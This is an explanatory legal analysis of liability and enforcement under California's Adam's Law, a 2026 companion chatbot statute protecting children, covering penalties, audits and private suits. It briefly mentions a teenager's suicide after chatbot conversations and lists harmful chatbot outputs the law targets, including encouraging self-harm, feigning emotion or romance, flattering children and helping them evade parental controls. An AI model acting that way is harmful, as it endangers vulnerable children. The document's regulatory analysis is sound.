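# Civil liability and enforcement under Adam's Law, California's companion chatbot law for children

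## What the law requires, of whom and from when

Adam's Law is a California statute that protects children who use companion chatbots, AI systems that can keep a person company as well as answer questions. It sets safety rules for their operators and makes operators that break the rules financially liable. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, SB 1119, on September 10, 2026. The Senate had passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the bill's three authors. The law's main provisions are sections 21810 to 21818 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces.

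The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, supported the bill and have sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

A public prosecutor (the Attorney General or certain local government lawyers) may sue an operator for civil penalties for violating any part of the law. A child who suffers actual harm because an operator broke certain duties may sue the operator for damages, or a parent or guardian may sue on the child's behalf.

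By early December 2026 no court had applied the statute, and most of its duties do not begin until July 1, 2027, so for now any account of liability under it is an interpretation of its text. News coverage shows no suit challenging it. The technology trade group NetChoice went to court against California in October over a different law, AB 56, which covers social media warnings (Bilyk, 2026, *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*).

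### The legal terms

A civil penalty is money that a court orders a lawbreaker to pay to the government. The prosecutor has to prove the violation, but not that anyone lost anything because of it. Unlike a criminal fine, a civil penalty does not involve a conviction.

A statute that creates a private right of action entitles an injured person to sue. Many statutes instead leave enforcement to officials, and an injured person can only complain to them.

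Families who sued chatbot companies before Adam's Law relied on older claims that don't depend on a chatbot statute, such as negligence and product liability. To prove negligence, the person suing must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it fell short of what a reasonably careful company would have done, and that this failure caused the injury. Product liability depends more on the product than on the company's conduct. A maker or seller is liable for injuries caused by a defective design or a missing warning, and under California's strict form of the rule it can be liable even if it took care.

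When the injured person has died, a lawsuit can include a wrongful-death claim and a survival claim. A wrongful-death claim belongs to close surviving relatives and compensates them for their own loss, such as the loss of the dead person's companionship or financial support. A survival claim is the claim the dead person could have brought had they lived, and the estate or an heir pursues it. Parents who lose a child often bring both. For either claim, they must still prove an underlying wrong, such as negligence or a defective product.

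Adam's Law leaves these older claims in place because, under section 21817, its duties and remedies add to those in other law.

### Which chatbots and which operators

The definition of a companion chatbot comes from SB 243, California's first companion chatbot law, in force since January 1, 2026. In the text at LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), it is an AI system that talks in ordinary language, gives adaptive, human-like replies and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Those capabilities include showing human-like features and being able to keep up a relationship over several interactions. The definition leaves out:

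- a bot that people use only for customer service, business operations, productivity and analysis of source material, internal research or technical help
- a bot inside a video game that keeps to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or carry on a conversation about anything else
- a stand-alone speaker with a voice assistant, as long as it sustains no relationship across interactions and is unlikely to produce replies that stir the user's emotions.

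The definition depends on what a chatbot is "capable of", so a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT can meet it without having friendship as its purpose. It has the capabilities in the definition if it can recall earlier conversations and respond warmly to a lonely user. The exclusion is for bots with "only" a productivity use, so it does not apply to a chatbot that people also use to talk about their lives. In *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude that the law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. Another firm, Bass, Berry & Sims, had already read SB 243 the same way, concluding that a chatbot's purpose does not decide whether that law covers it.

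The broad reading of the definition is better than the narrower ones, because the definition depends on neither design nor marketing, and legislators named the law after a boy who used a general-purpose chatbot. The law firm Perkins Coie took a narrower view, stressing SB 243's "narrow focus" and describing the covered chatbots as ones designed to engage users socially or emotionally. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for a June hearing, called companion chatbots systems "marketed specifically" to give emotional support and simulate relationships. An operator could offer that analysis to a court as evidence of what legislators intended. It is less certain that the definition covers a chatbot whose memory has been removed altogether, because the operator could argue that the product can no longer sustain a relationship. A chatbot with memory switched off only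 for children would still be covered, because it would still have the capability.

An operator is a person who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California. Adam's Law exempts universities and colleges when they provide a chatbot exclusively for educational settings, and employers when they provide one exclusively to their own personnel for work. It has no matching exemption for primary and secondary schools. Most duties apply only to operators that allow children to use their chatbots, though an operator that bars children must still work out users' ages and publish an account of how it does so.

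### Working out who is a child

Section 21811 requires every operator either to determine each user's age or to apply the child protections to everybody. An operator that applies them to everybody puts adults under the same time limits and memory settings, and may lift these only for a user it actually knows to be an adult. Eichen and Leong note that under many other states' chatbot laws, protections for minors apply only once an operator knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor.

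An operator that determines ages starts from a signal created by another California statute, the Digital Age Assurance Act. The amended text at CalMatters (2026) sets out how the signal works:

1. When someone sets up an account on a device, the operating system's provider asks for the age or birth date of the device's main user.
2. When a user downloads and launches an app, the app's developer requests the signal from the operating system or the app store.
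3. The signal places the user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
4. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range, even if the developer ignores the signal.

The signal is only as accurate as the information the account holder entered. If a developer has its own clear and convincing information that the age is wrong, it must use that information instead. An operator whose account records plainly show that a supposed adult is 14 could not rely on the signal. A developer that makes a good-faith effort to comply is not liable for an erroneous signal, but neither statute settles whether that protection applies in a suit under Adam's Law.

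The signal will often be missing when someone opens a chatbot in a web browser. The operator must then use the standard in California's 2024 social media law, quoted in Jones Day's *California Attorney General Publishes Proposed Regulations Implementing Social Media Addiction Law* (2026), of having "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor". The Attorney General proposed regulations on that standard on May 15, 2026. According to Eichen and Leong, the draft accepts facial age estimation, government identification and cryptographic checks that reveal only whether the user is a minor. It rejects a user's unsupported statement of age. Operators preparing for January are working from this draft. The final regulations are due by January 1, 2027, but the California Attorney General's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026) lists them as still under review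 after public comment, with a further review of up to 30 working days to follow.

### The duties toward children

Under section 21812(a), an operator must carry out and document a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment covers four kinds of harm from a child's use of the chatbot:

- physical harm or financial loss that the operator could reasonably foresee
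- severe harm to a child's mind or emotions, if the operator could reasonably foresee it and a reasonable child would suffer it
- highly offensive intrusions on privacy rights that the law protects
- unlawful discrimination.

The operator must summarise its test results and describe its methods. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify running no other tests. It must then take measures that reasonably reduce each risk it found, and document them. A chatbot already on the market on July 1, 2027 seems to need no assessment until its next material update. Developers update these systems often, so the delay will usually be short. The operator must also publish a child safety policy that describes its protections in general terms.

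The duties that most directly concern a child's conversations are in section 21812(d), which has seven numbered paragraphs. A harmed child can sue over only paragraphs 1 to 5.

1. The operator must have a documented crisis protocol to reduce the risk that the chatbot promotes suicide or self-harm to a child, and must refer children to a crisis service from within the product. If it determines that a threat of suicide or self-harm is credible and imminent, it must notify a linked parent, provided that doing so does not endanger the child, or give the child a direct connection to the 988 crisis line or an equivalent.
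2. It must provide safeguards such as usage reminders and disclosures that a child can notice and understand.
3. It must set defaults that only a parent can change: no memory carried from one conversation to the next, no push notifications, at most one hour in a single session and at most two hours a day across all of the operator's companion chatbots. If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay as they are. For users aged 16 and 17 the operator may turn memory on by default, but only with effective guardrails that stop it from wearing down the other safety measures.
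4. It must tell the child, periodically and in suitable language, that they are dealing with an AI system.
5. It must take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen kinds of output.
6. It must design an interface in which children and parents can find and use the protections, and test it with samples of both.
7. It must give outsiders a way to report child-safety incidents to it.

The fourteen outputs in paragraph 5 vary widely in seriousness. The most serious are encouraging a child toward self-harm, suicidal thinking, drugs, alcohol, disordered eating or harm to others, and engaging in or depicting obscene or sexual abuse material. The list also includes attempting to diagnose or treat the child, unless the chatbot is a federally regulated medical device, and discouraging the child from taking a health or safety concern to a suitable adult. Other entries concern emotional attachment: claiming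 to be human, conscious or capable of emotion, expressing romantic interest, claiming a special understanding of the child, encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and flattering the child excessively. The rest are discouraging breaks, soliciting purchases to keep the relationship going, showing advertising that breaks the law's limits, and helping a child bypass parental controls or hide their use. The chatbot may still give a child age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect or bullying.

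Paragraph 5 requires only "reasonable measures" to prevent forbidden replies, so one such reply does not by itself prove a violation. A dispute would probably depend on what the operator tested, filtered and monitored before the reply appeared. A court can recognise some forbidden replies, such as a declaration of love, more easily than others, such as praise that is "disproportionate to the context".

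Under section 21812.5, when an operator has given notice of an imminent threat, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must make sure that a parent knows, if practicable. It must also keep the conversations that show self-harm or the risk of it in an exportable form for at least three years, and a family's lawyers would want those records too.

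Section 21813 prohibits an operator from showing a child advertising based on tracking across other services, or targeting advertisements using personal information from the child's chats. The operator may show labelled advertisements that fit the current session, using the child's age, rough location, device and expressed interest in goods or services. It may not sell personal information it gathered through the chatbot, or use manipulative interface designs to steer children or parents away from the safety controls.

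### Which audit rules apply

Section 21814 requires an independent child safety audit every two years. An operator whose chatbot is already public must complete one by January 1, 2029, and a chatbot that first appears after that date needs one before release. An update that raises the risk to children also requires an audit before release. The operator sends a summary to the Attorney General, who may obtain the full report for cause and use it in enforcement. The report is otherwise confidential. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes Adam's Law as the only US law to require both risk assessments and audits of this kind from companion chatbot operators.

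The statute contains two versions of section 21814, and which one operates depends on AB 1405, a separate bill that creates a state registry of AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that the bill became law on September 9, 2026, and the bill's text sets no delayed effective date. Under California's usual rule, it takes effect on January 1, 2027, just in time to bring the second version into operation.

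The choice affects how much an audit is worth as evidence. The discarded version had detailed rules on auditors' independence and competence, and required the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. The operative version has neither. AB 1405 sets independence rules, but they apply to registered auditors, and registration does not begin until January 1, 2029. The law defines a child safety audit as one performed by an independent outside auditor, so an operator that completes its first audit in 2028 must still hire one. That auditor will not yet be subject to the registry's rules.

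### The timetable

| Date | What begins or falls due |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Adam's Law takes effect, including the age assurance duty and the enforcement provisions. Operating systems begin to collect ages for the signal. |
| July 1, 2027 | Risk assessments, child safety policies, the protections in section 21812(d), record-keeping after a crisis, and the advertising and data limits begin. The age signal must by then extend to older devices and previously downloaded apps. |
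| January 1, 2028 | Operators must have run their first interface tests with children and parents. The Attorney General must have opened a public channel for complaints about companion chatbots. |
| January 1, 2029 | First audits fall due for chatbots already on the market. From this date only registered auditors may perform them. |
| January 1, 2032 | The audit exemption for operators with under $500 million in gross revenue in the prior calendar year ends. |

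What looks like a drafting oversight may leave children with fewer protections in the first half of 2027. SB 243 requires operators to give users they know to be minors an AI disclosure and a break reminder every three hours, and to take measures against sexually explicit output. Adam's Law deletes those rules without delaying the deletion, so by its text they lapse on January 1, 2027, six months before their replacements take effect. In the meantime, children would keep only the protections that SB 243 gives every user, chiefly the suicide and self-harm protocol and a notice wherever a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. Tobey and colleagues report that Newsom signed a second law amending SB 243 on the same day as Adam's Law, so the gap will open only if that second law does not preserve the deleted rules.

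## Civil penalties sought by public prosecutors

Harmed children can sue only over violations of the first five paragraphs of section 21812(d), so public prosecutors enforce the rest of Adam's Law, including its rules on age assurance, risk assessments, advertising, personal data and audits. Prosecutors can sue even an operator that bars children if it fails to determine its users' ages or to publish how it does so. Section 21816(a), in GovBuddy's text of the law, sets out what prosecutors may obtain.

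### Who may sue, and for what

The law borrows its list of prosecutors from section 17204 of the same code. That section belongs to the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), California's general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The list includes:

- the Attorney General
- the district attorney of each county
- the city attorneys of cities with more than 750,000 people, and of San Francisco, which is both a city and a county
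- some county counsel (the lawyers who represent county governments) and, with the district attorney's consent, some city prosecutors.

In *Abbott Laboratories v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court allowed a district attorney to seek UCL penalties for violations both inside and outside the county. If courts read Adam's Law the same way, a local prosecutor could seek penalties for every affected child in California in a single suit.

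All of these prosecutors may ask for civil penalties, reasonable attorney's fees and any other relief the court thinks proper. Only the Attorney General may ask for an injunction, which orders a company to do or stop doing something, or for a declaration of what the law requires. A district attorney could therefore win penalties from an operator that sends children push notifications, but could not use this section to make the operator stop sending them. The power to award "any other relief" probably doesn't let other prosecutors obtain either remedy, because limiting those remedies to the Attorney General would then have no effect.

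A local prosecutor's office keeps the penalties it wins, which help pay for its later cases. Penalties the Attorney General wins go into the Public Rights Law Enforcement Special Fund, which pays for that office's enforcement work.

Adam's Law has no notice-and-cure period, a set time after a warning in which a company can fix a violation to avoid a penalty. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 gave businesses in substantial compliance 90 days to do this. It used the same formula of penalties per affected child as Adam's Law, at half the amounts. Lawmakers repealed and replaced the act this year, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Since they reused its formula in Adam's Law, they probably left out the cure period on purpose. An operator that fixes a violation quickly can still ask for a lower penalty, because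 the amounts in Adam's Law are maximums.

Prosecutors gain these powers on January 1, 2027, but for the first six months they will have little to enforce except age assurance. Even age assurance penalties will be hard to win, because a prosecutor would have to show that an operator's failure affected a child, and most of the protections the child would have missed do not begin until July.

### The formula

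For each violation, a court may order an operator to pay a penalty for every child affected. The maximum for each child is $5,000 if the operator was negligent and $15,000 if it acted intentionally. If there are several violations, the maximum penalties are added together.

If an operator has 10,000 child users in California and carelessly leaves push notifications on by default for all of them, the maximum penalty is 10,000 times $5,000, or $50 million. If it does so intentionally, the maximum is $150 million.

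If the one-hour session limit also fails for the same children, the maximum penalty doubles if each failed default is a separate violation, but stays the same if the operator has broken a single duty to provide the right defaults. A prosecutor might even count every notification as a violation. The table's figure for that method is based on each child receiving three notifications a day for 30 days.

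| What failed | How the court counts | Ceiling if negligent | Ceiling if intentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications | One violation | $50 million | $150 million |
| Notifications and session limit | One violation for all the defaults | $50 million | $150 million |
| Notifications and session limit | One violation for each default | $100 million | $300 million |
| Notifications | One violation for each of 900,000 notifications | $4.5 billion | $13.5 billion |

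The two failures may differ in fault and in the number of children affected. If the operator chose to leave notifications on but carelessly broke the session limit, separate counting would give $150 million for the notifications plus $50 million for the session limit. If the session limit failed for only 4,000 of the children, the second amount would fall to $20 million.

### What counts as one violation

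Adam's Law does not specify how to count violations. The best reading is that each failed default is a separate violation, because the four default settings protect a child in different ways and the penalty applies to "each" violation. An operator would argue that paragraph 3 imposes one duty, to provide defaults that do everything on the list, and that an operator breaks this duty once however many settings fail.

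The operator could also cite *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), in which the state sought penalties from door-to-door encyclopedia sellers under California's false advertising law. The California Supreme Court decided that the number of violations depended on how many people the sellers had misled, not on how many false statements each person heard. By analogy, an operator that failed a child in two ways would have committed one violation. But the penalty formula in the false advertising law doesn't mention victims, so the court had to choose between counting people and counting statements. Adam's Law already multiplies the penalty by the number of children, so the words "each violation" would add nothing if they also meant one violation for each child.

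Counting every missed notification as a separate violation is much harder to defend. An earlier draft of the bill did so for reminders that the chatbot is an AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) records that business groups objected. The enacted law has no such rule. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) shows that the Assembly amended the bill on August 17 and August 28, after the committee's analysis. An operator would argue that legislators considered such a rule and dropped it.

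Prosecutors have a precedent for large violation counts. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court largely upheld penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted about 275,000 violations, based on individual marketing communications, and set a penalty of $1,250 for each, or about $344 million in total. The appeals court reduced this to about $302 million by removing the penalties for spoken sales communications, because the state had not proved what the company's representatives said in them.

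That case makes it easier to count violations by item than by person when the item itself breaks the law, as a misleading brochure does. Most of the duties in Adam's Law work differently. If a chatbot tells a child 40 times that it loves them because the operator never tested for romantic replies, the missing safeguard is the violation of paragraph 5, and the 40 replies are evidence of it. A prosecutor might still count two violations if the operator had also failed to guard against another output on that paragraph's list, such as encouraging disordered eating.

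The part of the ruling about spoken communications also matters because, to prove that a chatbot gave forbidden replies, a prosecutor would need records of what it told each child or a reliable way to estimate this from a sample. If the violation is a faulty default setting, the prosecutor can prove it for every account at once.

### Which children are affected

The law does not define an "affected" child either. The word must include children who were not injured, because the next part of the section, on private suits, uses the narrower phrase "suffers an actual harm". If legislators had wanted prosecutors to prove harm to each child, they could have repeated that phrase.

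In the notifications example, a court could count every child whose account had the wrong setting, or only the children who received a notification. A child who had already blocked notifications on the phone would count only under the broader reading. The narrower reading is closer to the ordinary sense of "affected", since it is hard to say how a setting affected a child who never noticed any result. It also makes the prosecutor's work harder, though the operator's delivery records should show who received notifications. A court would probably count only children in California, because the duties apply to chatbots that operators make available to users in the state.

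Some violations may affect no child directly. An operator might post the public summary of an audit a month late, or publish a child safety policy with a section missing. A prosecutor could argue that every child user lost some protection, but the connection is weak. If the court found no affected child, the penalty under the formula would be zero. The Attorney General could still seek an injunction, but a district attorney would gain little under this section beyond attorney's fees.

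Failing to carry out a risk assessment falls between these examples. It is partly a paperwork failure, but the law requires the assessment so that operators find and reduce risks before children encounter them. The prosecutor's case would be stronger if children later encountered a risk that a competent assessment would have found.

### Negligent, intentional or neither

The maximum penalty for an intentional violation is three times that for a negligent one, but the law defines neither term. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supported the bill, asked for definitions. Staff thought them unnecessary because the words are common in tort law, the law of civil wrongs, according to the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). A court would probably start with the tort meanings. In tort law, a company is negligent if it takes less care than a reasonable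 company would. It acts intentionally if it means to bring about a result or knows that the result is substantially certain.

On that approach, a violation can be intentional even if the operator did not mean to break the law. A company might switch notifications on for everyone because it wrongly believes that its product is not a companion chatbot. A prosecutor could call the violation intentional because the company chose the setting and knew that children would receive the notifications. The company would reply that the higher penalty is for operators that knowingly disobey the law, and that otherwise almost every design decision would fall into the higher tier. The text does not settle the point, but the tort meaning favours the prosecutor. An honest mistake about whether the law covers a product may do more to reduce the penalty than to change the tier.

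A negligent violation can also become intentional if the operator learns of it and doesn't fix it. If an update accidentally switches notifications on, the operator may at first have been only careless. But if it leaves them on after its own staff, a parent or an auditor reports the fault, it does so deliberately. The reporting channel that paragraph 7 requires will therefore warn operators of faults and give prosecutors dated proof of what operators knew.

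A violation can also be neither negligent nor intentional, in which case neither penalty tier applies. Suppose an operator carefully tests an update, but a fault that no reasonable test would have caught disables the session limit, which is a required default. The Attorney General could seek an injunction, though an operator that had already fixed the fault would argue that there was nothing left to order.

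Such cases will be rarer under the duties that require only reasonable measures, because a prosecutor must show that the operator's measures were unreasonable, which is close to proving negligence. Violations without fault are more likely under the strict duties, such as the required default settings and the ban on selling children's data.

### How far below the ceiling a court might go

Adam's Law gives judges no list of factors for choosing an amount below the maximum. The main outside limit is constitutional. Both the US and California constitutions forbid excessive fines, and the California Supreme Court applied that rule to civil penalties in *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2005). The trial court had ordered the tobacco company to pay about $14.8 million for handing out free cigarettes on public grounds. The Supreme Court agreed that the company had broken state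 law, but sent the case back for a fuller inquiry into whether the sum was excessive. It directed courts to consider:

- how blameworthy the defendant was
- how the penalty compares with the harm
- what penalties similar statutes impose
- whether the defendant can pay.

An operator in the notifications example would have a good argument on harm, because an unwanted notification is a small intrusion and $5,000 for each child who received one is a large penalty. The argument would be much weaker for an operator that never built a crisis protocol, even if it had the same number of child users. An operator could also cite the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act as a similar statute with lower penalties. A prosecutor would answer that legislators knew of those amounts when they chose higher ones.

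A defendant's ability to pay can help either the prosecutor or the defendant. The Johnson & Johnson court rejected the company's claim that its penalty was excessive, partly because the sum was a tiny share of the company's net worth. But a court would be unlikely to order a start-up with annual revenue of $3 million to pay $50 million for a faulty setting.

The maximum penalties therefore poorly predict what operators will pay. The Johnson & Johnson trial judge chose half of the UCL's maximum for each violation, in a case about a long-running campaign that misled doctors and patients. Half of the maximum in the notifications example would be $25 million, and a court could reasonably impose far less for a brief and careless failure. The maximums matter more in settlement talks, where an operator has to consider the worst result as well as the likely one.

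### Adding penalties under the UCL

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) forbids unlawful business practices, and a prosecutor can base a UCL claim on a violation of almost any other law. Public prosecutors may seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation. Section 21816(c) of Adam's Law provides that a violation cannot support a "private cause of action" under the UCL. Gonzalez (2026), in *CALIFORNIA OPENS THE COURTHOUSE DOOR*, explains that families therefore cannot base a UCL claim on a violation of Adam's Law. Section 21816(c) does not mention claims by prosecutors.

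A public UCL claim would be valuable in several ways:

- **Injunctions.** The UCL allows every prosecutor on the section 17204 list to seek one, so a district attorney could ask a court to switch the notifications off.
- **Fault.** A prosecutor need not prove negligence or intent, so the UCL could reach the careful operator whose session limit failed.
- **Time.** A prosecutor has four years to bring a UCL claim. Adam's Law sets no deadline of its own, and California's general limit for suits over penalties owed to the state is one year.
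- **Money.** If a court counted one UCL violation for each child in the notifications example, the claim would add up to $25 million.

The text supports the prosecutors because it bars only private UCL claims, which implies that public ones can continue. Section 21817 also makes the law's remedies cumulative with those in other laws, and the UCL has a similar rule. Johnson & Johnson paid penalties under both the UCL and California's false advertising law for the same marketing campaign.

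Adam's Law ties penalties to the operator's fault and lets only the Attorney General seek injunctions. Operators can reasonably respond that a district attorney who could obtain an injunction and no-fault penalties through the UCL would escape both limits. Courts sometimes hold for this reason that a specific set of remedies displaces a general one. The argument would be stronger if Adam's Law had no cumulative-remedies clause or did not mention the UCL. But legislators considered the UCL and closed it only to private plaintiffs, so a court will probably let prosecutors use it. The judge could still reduce the combined penalty if the two claims punished the same failure twice.

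Prosecutors can already bring claims under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) for violations of SB 243, the 2025 chatbot law. SB 243 provides for private suits and has no penalties for prosecutors to seek, but it doesn't exclude UCL claims. A prosecutor could, for example, sue an operator that has no suicide and self-harm protocol.

### How evidence reaches prosecutors

Some violations are easy to find without access to the operator's internal records. From July 2027, an investigator could open an account as a 13-year-old and see whether notifications arrive, whether the session ends after an hour and whether the chatbot remembers the previous day's conversation. The investigator could compare the results with the operator's published child safety policy. Other failures, such as a missing risk assessment, can be found only through internal records. The Attorney General can subpoena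 these before filing suit, under investigative powers that predate Adam's Law.

Complaints will be another source once the Attorney General's public channel opens, which must happen by January 1, 2028. Section 21815 does not require the office to investigate or answer each complaint, or to pass complaints to local prosecutors. But a series of similar complaints could show which product to examine and help establish when a fault began.

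The audits should provide the most detailed evidence, though the first ones for existing chatbots are not due until 2029. Within 30 business days of receiving an audit report, the operator must send the Attorney General a summary. The summary must cover the operator's policies and internal controls, the measures it took against risks to children, and its tests of those measures. It must also describe and explain any material departure from the law's requirements. A responsible officer must attest that the summary is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. The operator must post a shorter summary on its website within 90 days.

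The Attorney General may request the full report "for cause", another term the law does not define. A departure described in the summary would be an obvious cause, and a cluster of complaints might be enough. The operator then has 30 business days to provide it. The operator may make reasonable redactions to protect trade secrets and individual privacy, but must tell the Attorney General that it has withheld material and why.

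A report held by the Attorney General is confidential, so journalists and competitors cannot obtain it through a public-records request. In its June 2026 analysis of a parallel bill, AB 2023, the Senate Judiciary Committee said the reason was to protect proprietary information. The Attorney General may still use the report for enforcement. The law does not specify how much of the report the Attorney General may quote in a public court filing, so an operator would probably ask the judge to seal any quoted passages.

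Local prosecutors have a weaker position. The draft that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July allowed the Attorney General to share audit reports with them. The enacted text omits that permission, and its confidentiality rule applies "notwithstanding any other law". A district attorney may therefore have to get the report from the operator, by subpoena or through discovery (the exchange of evidence once a suit has begun). The confidentiality rule covers only reports submitted to the Attorney General, so it should not protect the operator's own copy. The operator must keep that copy, unredacted, while the chatbot is in use and for five years afterwards.

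Operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue are exempt from audits until 2032, so cases against them will depend on complaints, outside tests and subpoenas.

### What enforcement may cost the state

No committee produced a firm estimate of enforcement costs. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026) put the cost to the state's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General leads, at least in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year if the department hired enforcement staff, and probably at zero if it chose not to enforce the law. The department could not supply a figure in time. It had reported a cost of about $500,000 or less for an earlier chatbot bill that Newsom vetoed, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

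The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) also projected significant one-time costs for writing audit regulations and major annual costs for a public report on the audits, but legislators removed both tasks from the final version of Adam's Law. The Attorney General still has to run the complaint channel and receive the audit summaries.

Courts will also bear some of the cost. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations puts the cost of running a courtroom at about $1,000 an hour, and the total depends on how many cases prosecutors and families file. The Senate committee could not say how many operators do business in California, but it cited one estimate that more than 100 companion chatbot apps are in use worldwide.

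These sums are small compared with the possible penalties. One percent of the $50 million ceiling in the notifications example is $500,000, enough to cover the low end of the staffing estimate for at least a year. A contested case against a large company could cost far more than that, and the state would have to pay its lawyers and expert witnesses for years before collecting anything. The Attorney General and the larger local offices can afford only a few such cases at a time, so they are likely to choose operators with many child users and failures that are easy to prove.

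## Lawsuits by harmed children and their parents

Prosecutors are likely to choose cases that affect many children, so compensation for a single injured child will usually depend on a private lawsuit. Under section 21816(b) of Adam's Law, in the text at GovBuddy, the child must prove that:

- the company is an operator that owes children the duties in section 21812(d)
- it violated one of the first five paragraphs of that section
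- the child suffered actual harm
- the violation caused the harm
- the harm exceeds $1,000 if it is financial, or amounts to serious emotional distress if it is emotional.

A child who sues does not have to prove negligence or intent, although a prosecutor seeking penalties does. An operator whose session limit fails despite careful testing could therefore avoid a civil penalty but still owe damages to a child who was harmed during the extra hours.

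### Operators and duties outside the private claim

The duties that support a private suit apply only to operators that allow children. It is less clear whether a child can sue an operator that mistook them for an adult.

Only prosecutors can enforce some of the law's duties, including age assurance, risk assessments, audits and the limits on advertising and data. A child cannot sue over a violation of these duties, but the child's lawyer can still use the violation as evidence. For example, if an operator never assessed the risk of simulated romance, the lawyer can argue that the operator did not take reasonable measures against that risk.

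One of the fourteen outputs in paragraph 5 is advertising that appears during a conversation and breaks the limits in section 21813. A child could therefore also sue over an unlawful advertisement in the chat itself, if the operator took no reasonable measures to prevent it and the advertisement caused enough harm. If the same advertisement appeared in a banner beside the chat, probably only prosecutors could act.

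### Strict duties and reasonable measures

How hard a violation is to prove depends on the paragraph.

| Paragraph | What would show a violation | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Crisis protocol | No protocol, no referral to a crisis service, or no action after the operator determined that a threat was credible and imminent | The operator never determined that there was such a threat |
| 2. Safeguards | Reminders or disclosures that a child would be unlikely to notice or understand | The design was reasonable |
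| 3. Default settings | Memory, notifications or time limits set wrongly on the child's account | A linked parent changed the setting |
| 4. AI notice | No notice, or no repeat of it during a long session | The law sets no interval for repeating it |
| 5. Forbidden outputs | Forbidden replies, together with poor testing, filtering or monitoring | The measures were reasonable but imperfect |

The default settings are strict duties. If a 14-year-old's account allowed a three-hour session and no parent had changed the limit, the operator violated paragraph 3, even if its engineers were careful. The account's records should be enough to prove the violation.

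Paragraph 5 is much harder to sue under because it requires only reasonable measures. In the version that the Senate's privacy committee analysed in April 2026, any forbidden response from a chatbot was itself a violation. By July, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill instead required "measures that prevent" such responses, and the final text added "reasonable". An operator can use this history to argue that legislators accepted some forbidden responses from a well-run system.

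A child would therefore need evidence about the operator as well as the conversation. Useful evidence would include earlier complaints about the same kind of reply, internal test results that the operator ignored, or proof that competitors used a filter that this operator did not. A long run of forbidden replies would also suggest that the safeguards were weak. The operator's best evidence would be dated test results and a record of fixing faults quickly.

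Under paragraph 1, the operator must notify a parent or connect the child to a crisis line only when it "determines" that a threat is credible and imminent, and an operator with poor detection might never do so. The child would answer that the paragraph also requires a protocol that mitigates any material risk of the chatbot promoting suicide or self-harm, and that a protocol that misses obvious warnings does not meet this requirement. That argument is strong if the chatbot went on to encourage suicide or self-harm, but weaker if it only failed to react.

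### Actual harm

Adam's Law does not define actual harm. It defines "covered harm" for risk assessments, but the private claim does not use that term. In its June analysis, the Assembly Committee on Judiciary suggested that qualifying injuries might include self-harm, a worsened mental health condition, or a diagnosable psychological injury. It gave the example of a chatbot that discourages a child from telling an adult about a health concern, after which the child has a mental health episode. A court may consult the analysis but does not have to follow it.

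Gonzalez points out that children cannot sue over a violation that did not harm them. For example, a teenager who received forbidden notifications for a month and ignored them has no claim. Lost sleep and falling grades are probably too vague to count as harm by themselves, but they can help to prove emotional distress.

The law sets no minimum severity for physical harm. A child who self-harms after a chatbot encourages it has suffered actual harm even if the wound is minor, and does not also need to show serious emotional distress.

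Financial harm must exceed $1,000 "per child", so families cannot reach the threshold by adding their losses together. If a chatbot persuaded 5,000 children to spend $200 each, the total loss would be $1 million, but none of them could sue under this section for the money alone.

### Serious emotional distress

Emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress, another term that Adam's Law does not define. California courts will probably give it the meaning it already has in negligence cases, because they generally presume that legislators who use an established legal phrase intend its established meaning.

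That meaning comes from *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980). A doctor wrongly told a woman that she had syphilis, and staff told her to have her husband tested. She suspected him of infidelity, and the marriage broke up. The California Supreme Court let the husband sue for emotional distress although he had no physical injury. It held that distress is serious when a reasonable, "normally constituted" person could not adequately cope with it in the circumstances. The court trusted juries to tell real claims from false ones, with the help of medical testimony.

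Under California's standard jury instruction CACI 1620, emotional distress includes suffering, anguish, fright, grief, anxiety, worry, shock, humiliation and shame. It is serious "if an ordinary, reasonable person would be unable to cope with it".

Courts have applied the test strictly. In *Wong v. Jing* (2010), a dentist sued over a hostile online review, saying she had lost sleep and suffered an upset stomach and general anxiety. A California appeals court held that these symptoms were not enough, and treated "serious" distress as practically the same as the "severe" distress that other claims require. A child who felt embarrassed or sad after a chatbot's declarations of love would probably lose for the same reason, but one who stopped attending school or needed months of treatment would have a much better case.

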